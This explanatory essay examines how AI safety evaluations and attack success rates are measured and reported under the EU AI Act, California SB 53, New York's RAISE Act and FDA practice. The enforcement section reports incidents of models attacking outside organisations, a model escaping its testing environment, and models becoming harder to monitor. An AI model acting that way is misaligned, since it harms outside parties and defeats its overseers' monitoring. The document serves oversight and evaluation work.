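Suppose the earlier model answered 60% of 200 biology questions correctly and the new one answered 61%. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 points lower to 11 points higher. The new model may be considerably more capable, even though a provider could call the one-point rise negligible.

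The safety margin suggests a stricter rule, which would require the provider to rule out any increase above, say, two percentage points. If the two models were equally good, the provider would need about 7,400 questions per model for an 80% chance of ruling out such an increase at 95% confidence. Comparing the models question by question would reduce that number. The Code lets the provider choose the rule, even though a model that qualifies can be exempt from outside evaluation.

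### What the regulator gets to read

The provider's report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and explain how the testers ran and scored each evaluation. It must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can easily miss rare successes. If this rule applied to the bank's test, five random responses would have a 14% chance of including any of the 30 successes. A reader would need about 95 responses for a 95% chance of seeing one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the provider must include any particular transcripts that matter for understanding a risk.

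Measure 10.1 requires providers to keep documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, compared with six months for the operating logs of high-risk systems. The documentation is a detailed description of the evaluations, their results and the strategies behind them, but the measure doesn't mention the full set of responses. A provider could keep the description for ten years and delete the transcripts, so a second judge couldn't review them. The provider may also have retired the model by then, in which case nobody could repeat the test.

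### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

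The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers and had found the regulator very cooperative before enforcement began.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Her description doesn't mention test logs, attack counts or sample sizes. The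 question about evaluators' access is the closest to what an auditor would ask, but the answer would describe a test's conditions, not its results.

The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had attacked outside organisations. According to press reports summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Some of these incidents happened during tests, and *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment.

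Uuk also describes an open letter in which three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers say about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results. An auditor would agree, because auditors don't rely on a company's word alone.

### Rules for the Commission's own tests

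According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has requested isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out detailed rules for these evaluations. It took effect on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

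The regulation gives the Commission much better access than the bank has. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the servers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the system while using it. It can also set a minimum connection speed, which matters when testing for rare failures. At ten requests a minute, the 29,956 trials needed to rule out a failure rate of 0.01% would take about 50 hours for single-message attacks, and much longer for attacks that span a conversation.

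Where necessary to protect the test, the Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record it. This stops the provider from learning the prompts and training its model to refuse them, but it also removes an independent check on the evidence. The bank's auditor could compare the bank's log with the supplier's bill. Without those logs, the provider may not be able to tell whether the Commission made 1,000 attempts or 4,000.

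Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider receives the documents mentioned in those findings, with confidential parts removed. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the file without redactions, but they have no right to the Commission's internal documents. If the Commission relied on an attack success rate, the outcome of a dispute could depend on whether those experts could see every trial, including the failed attacks.

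The regulation has no rules on sample size, repeated runs, judge errors or confidence levels, though it has detailed rules on the independence of experts and sets a minimum font size for the provider's reply. The Commission's evaluators will have to decide how to handle these statistical matters for each test, and they would be wise to write down their decisions before the first trial, for the same reasons as the bank.

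### Article 15 and high-risk systems

The bank would face different duties if it used AI to decide who gets a loan. Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The instructions for use must include the system's accuracy level and how the provider measured it. Providers must also protect the system against attempts to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses, including inputs designed to make the model err.

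Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "appropriate" levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but doesn't set numerical thresholds. An accuracy figure alone wouldn't show how well a system resists attacks. A credit model could be right about 95% of ordinary applicants and still approve anyone who added a certain sentence to the form, so a bank using it would also need to report an attack success rate.

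Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, comes closest to setting a statistical pass mark. The 2024 text requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The bank's dated plan with a 5% limit would fit well if it also specified the trial unit and the decision rule.

Parliament and the Council postponed these duties in July 2026 through an amending law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the amendments with the original text. According to the official version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for certain regulated products. The logging rules apply from the same dates.

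A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. If the bank launched a credit model in November 2027, it could run the model for years without meeting Article 15. Replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant change. The bank should decide early how it would treat such an update, because the supplier may give it little time to prepare a test.

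### California and New York

The two best-known American state laws on advanced AI also focus on the largest developers and the most serious harms. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

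SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can be held accountable for the claims in its summary. The summary usually doesn't contain enough detail to recalculate an attack success rate. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law sets no number of trials, confidence level or maximum attack success rate.

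The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature originally passed in June 2025 required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the testing procedure. It also required them to keep those records while the model was in use and for five years afterward. That would have been more useful to an auditor than anything in SB 53, because it covered the procedure as well as the conclusion. But the bill didn't define how close a replicated result had to be to the original.

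Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so the June text may not match what New York requires now. If the bank's supplier cites the replication rule as proof that its records are complete, the auditor should ask to see that rule in the amended law and ask for the records either way.

### How the FDA judges a variable result

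Regulators of medical products have long based decisions on samples. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR. This software examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. Its maker tested it on patients at ten primary care sites. The targets, set in advance, were to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease and clear at least 82.5% of the rest.

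The software detected 173 of 198 patients with the disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of 621 without it (89.5%). Abràmoff and colleagues, who published the trial in 2018, counted both targets as met. The bank's stricter rule requires the whole interval to be on the right side of the limit. Under that rule, the software would have missed its detection target, because the Wilson interval for detection is 82% to 91%. It would have easily met the target for clearing patients without the disease, where the interval is 87% to 92%.

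A regulator can reasonably accept the looser rule if the benefit of earlier treatment justifies the risk. Anyone can examine that choice because the targets, the counts and the unit (one patient) are all public. A reader who prefers the stricter rule can apply it in a minute, which is impossible with most of the system cards that Kaur reviewed.

The FDA's problem is also easier in some ways. The maker could recruit patients from the kind of clinic that would use the software, and compare the software's verdicts with those of expert graders. A patient's eye doesn't change in response to the software's last answer, whereas an attacker rewrites the prompt after every refusal. The bank can fix the unit, the reference verdict and the target in advance, as the FDA does, but it can't assume that next month's attackers will resemble those in its sample.

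The FDA's approach to updates would be easier to copy. Under guidance it completed in December 2024, a maker can submit a plan that lists the changes it expects to make to its AI software, the tests for each change and the results that would be acceptable. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan and the tests succeed. Other significant changes may need a new review. The bank could ask its supplier for similar notice of planned model updates, and agree with its auditor in advance which ones would require the full 299 trials.
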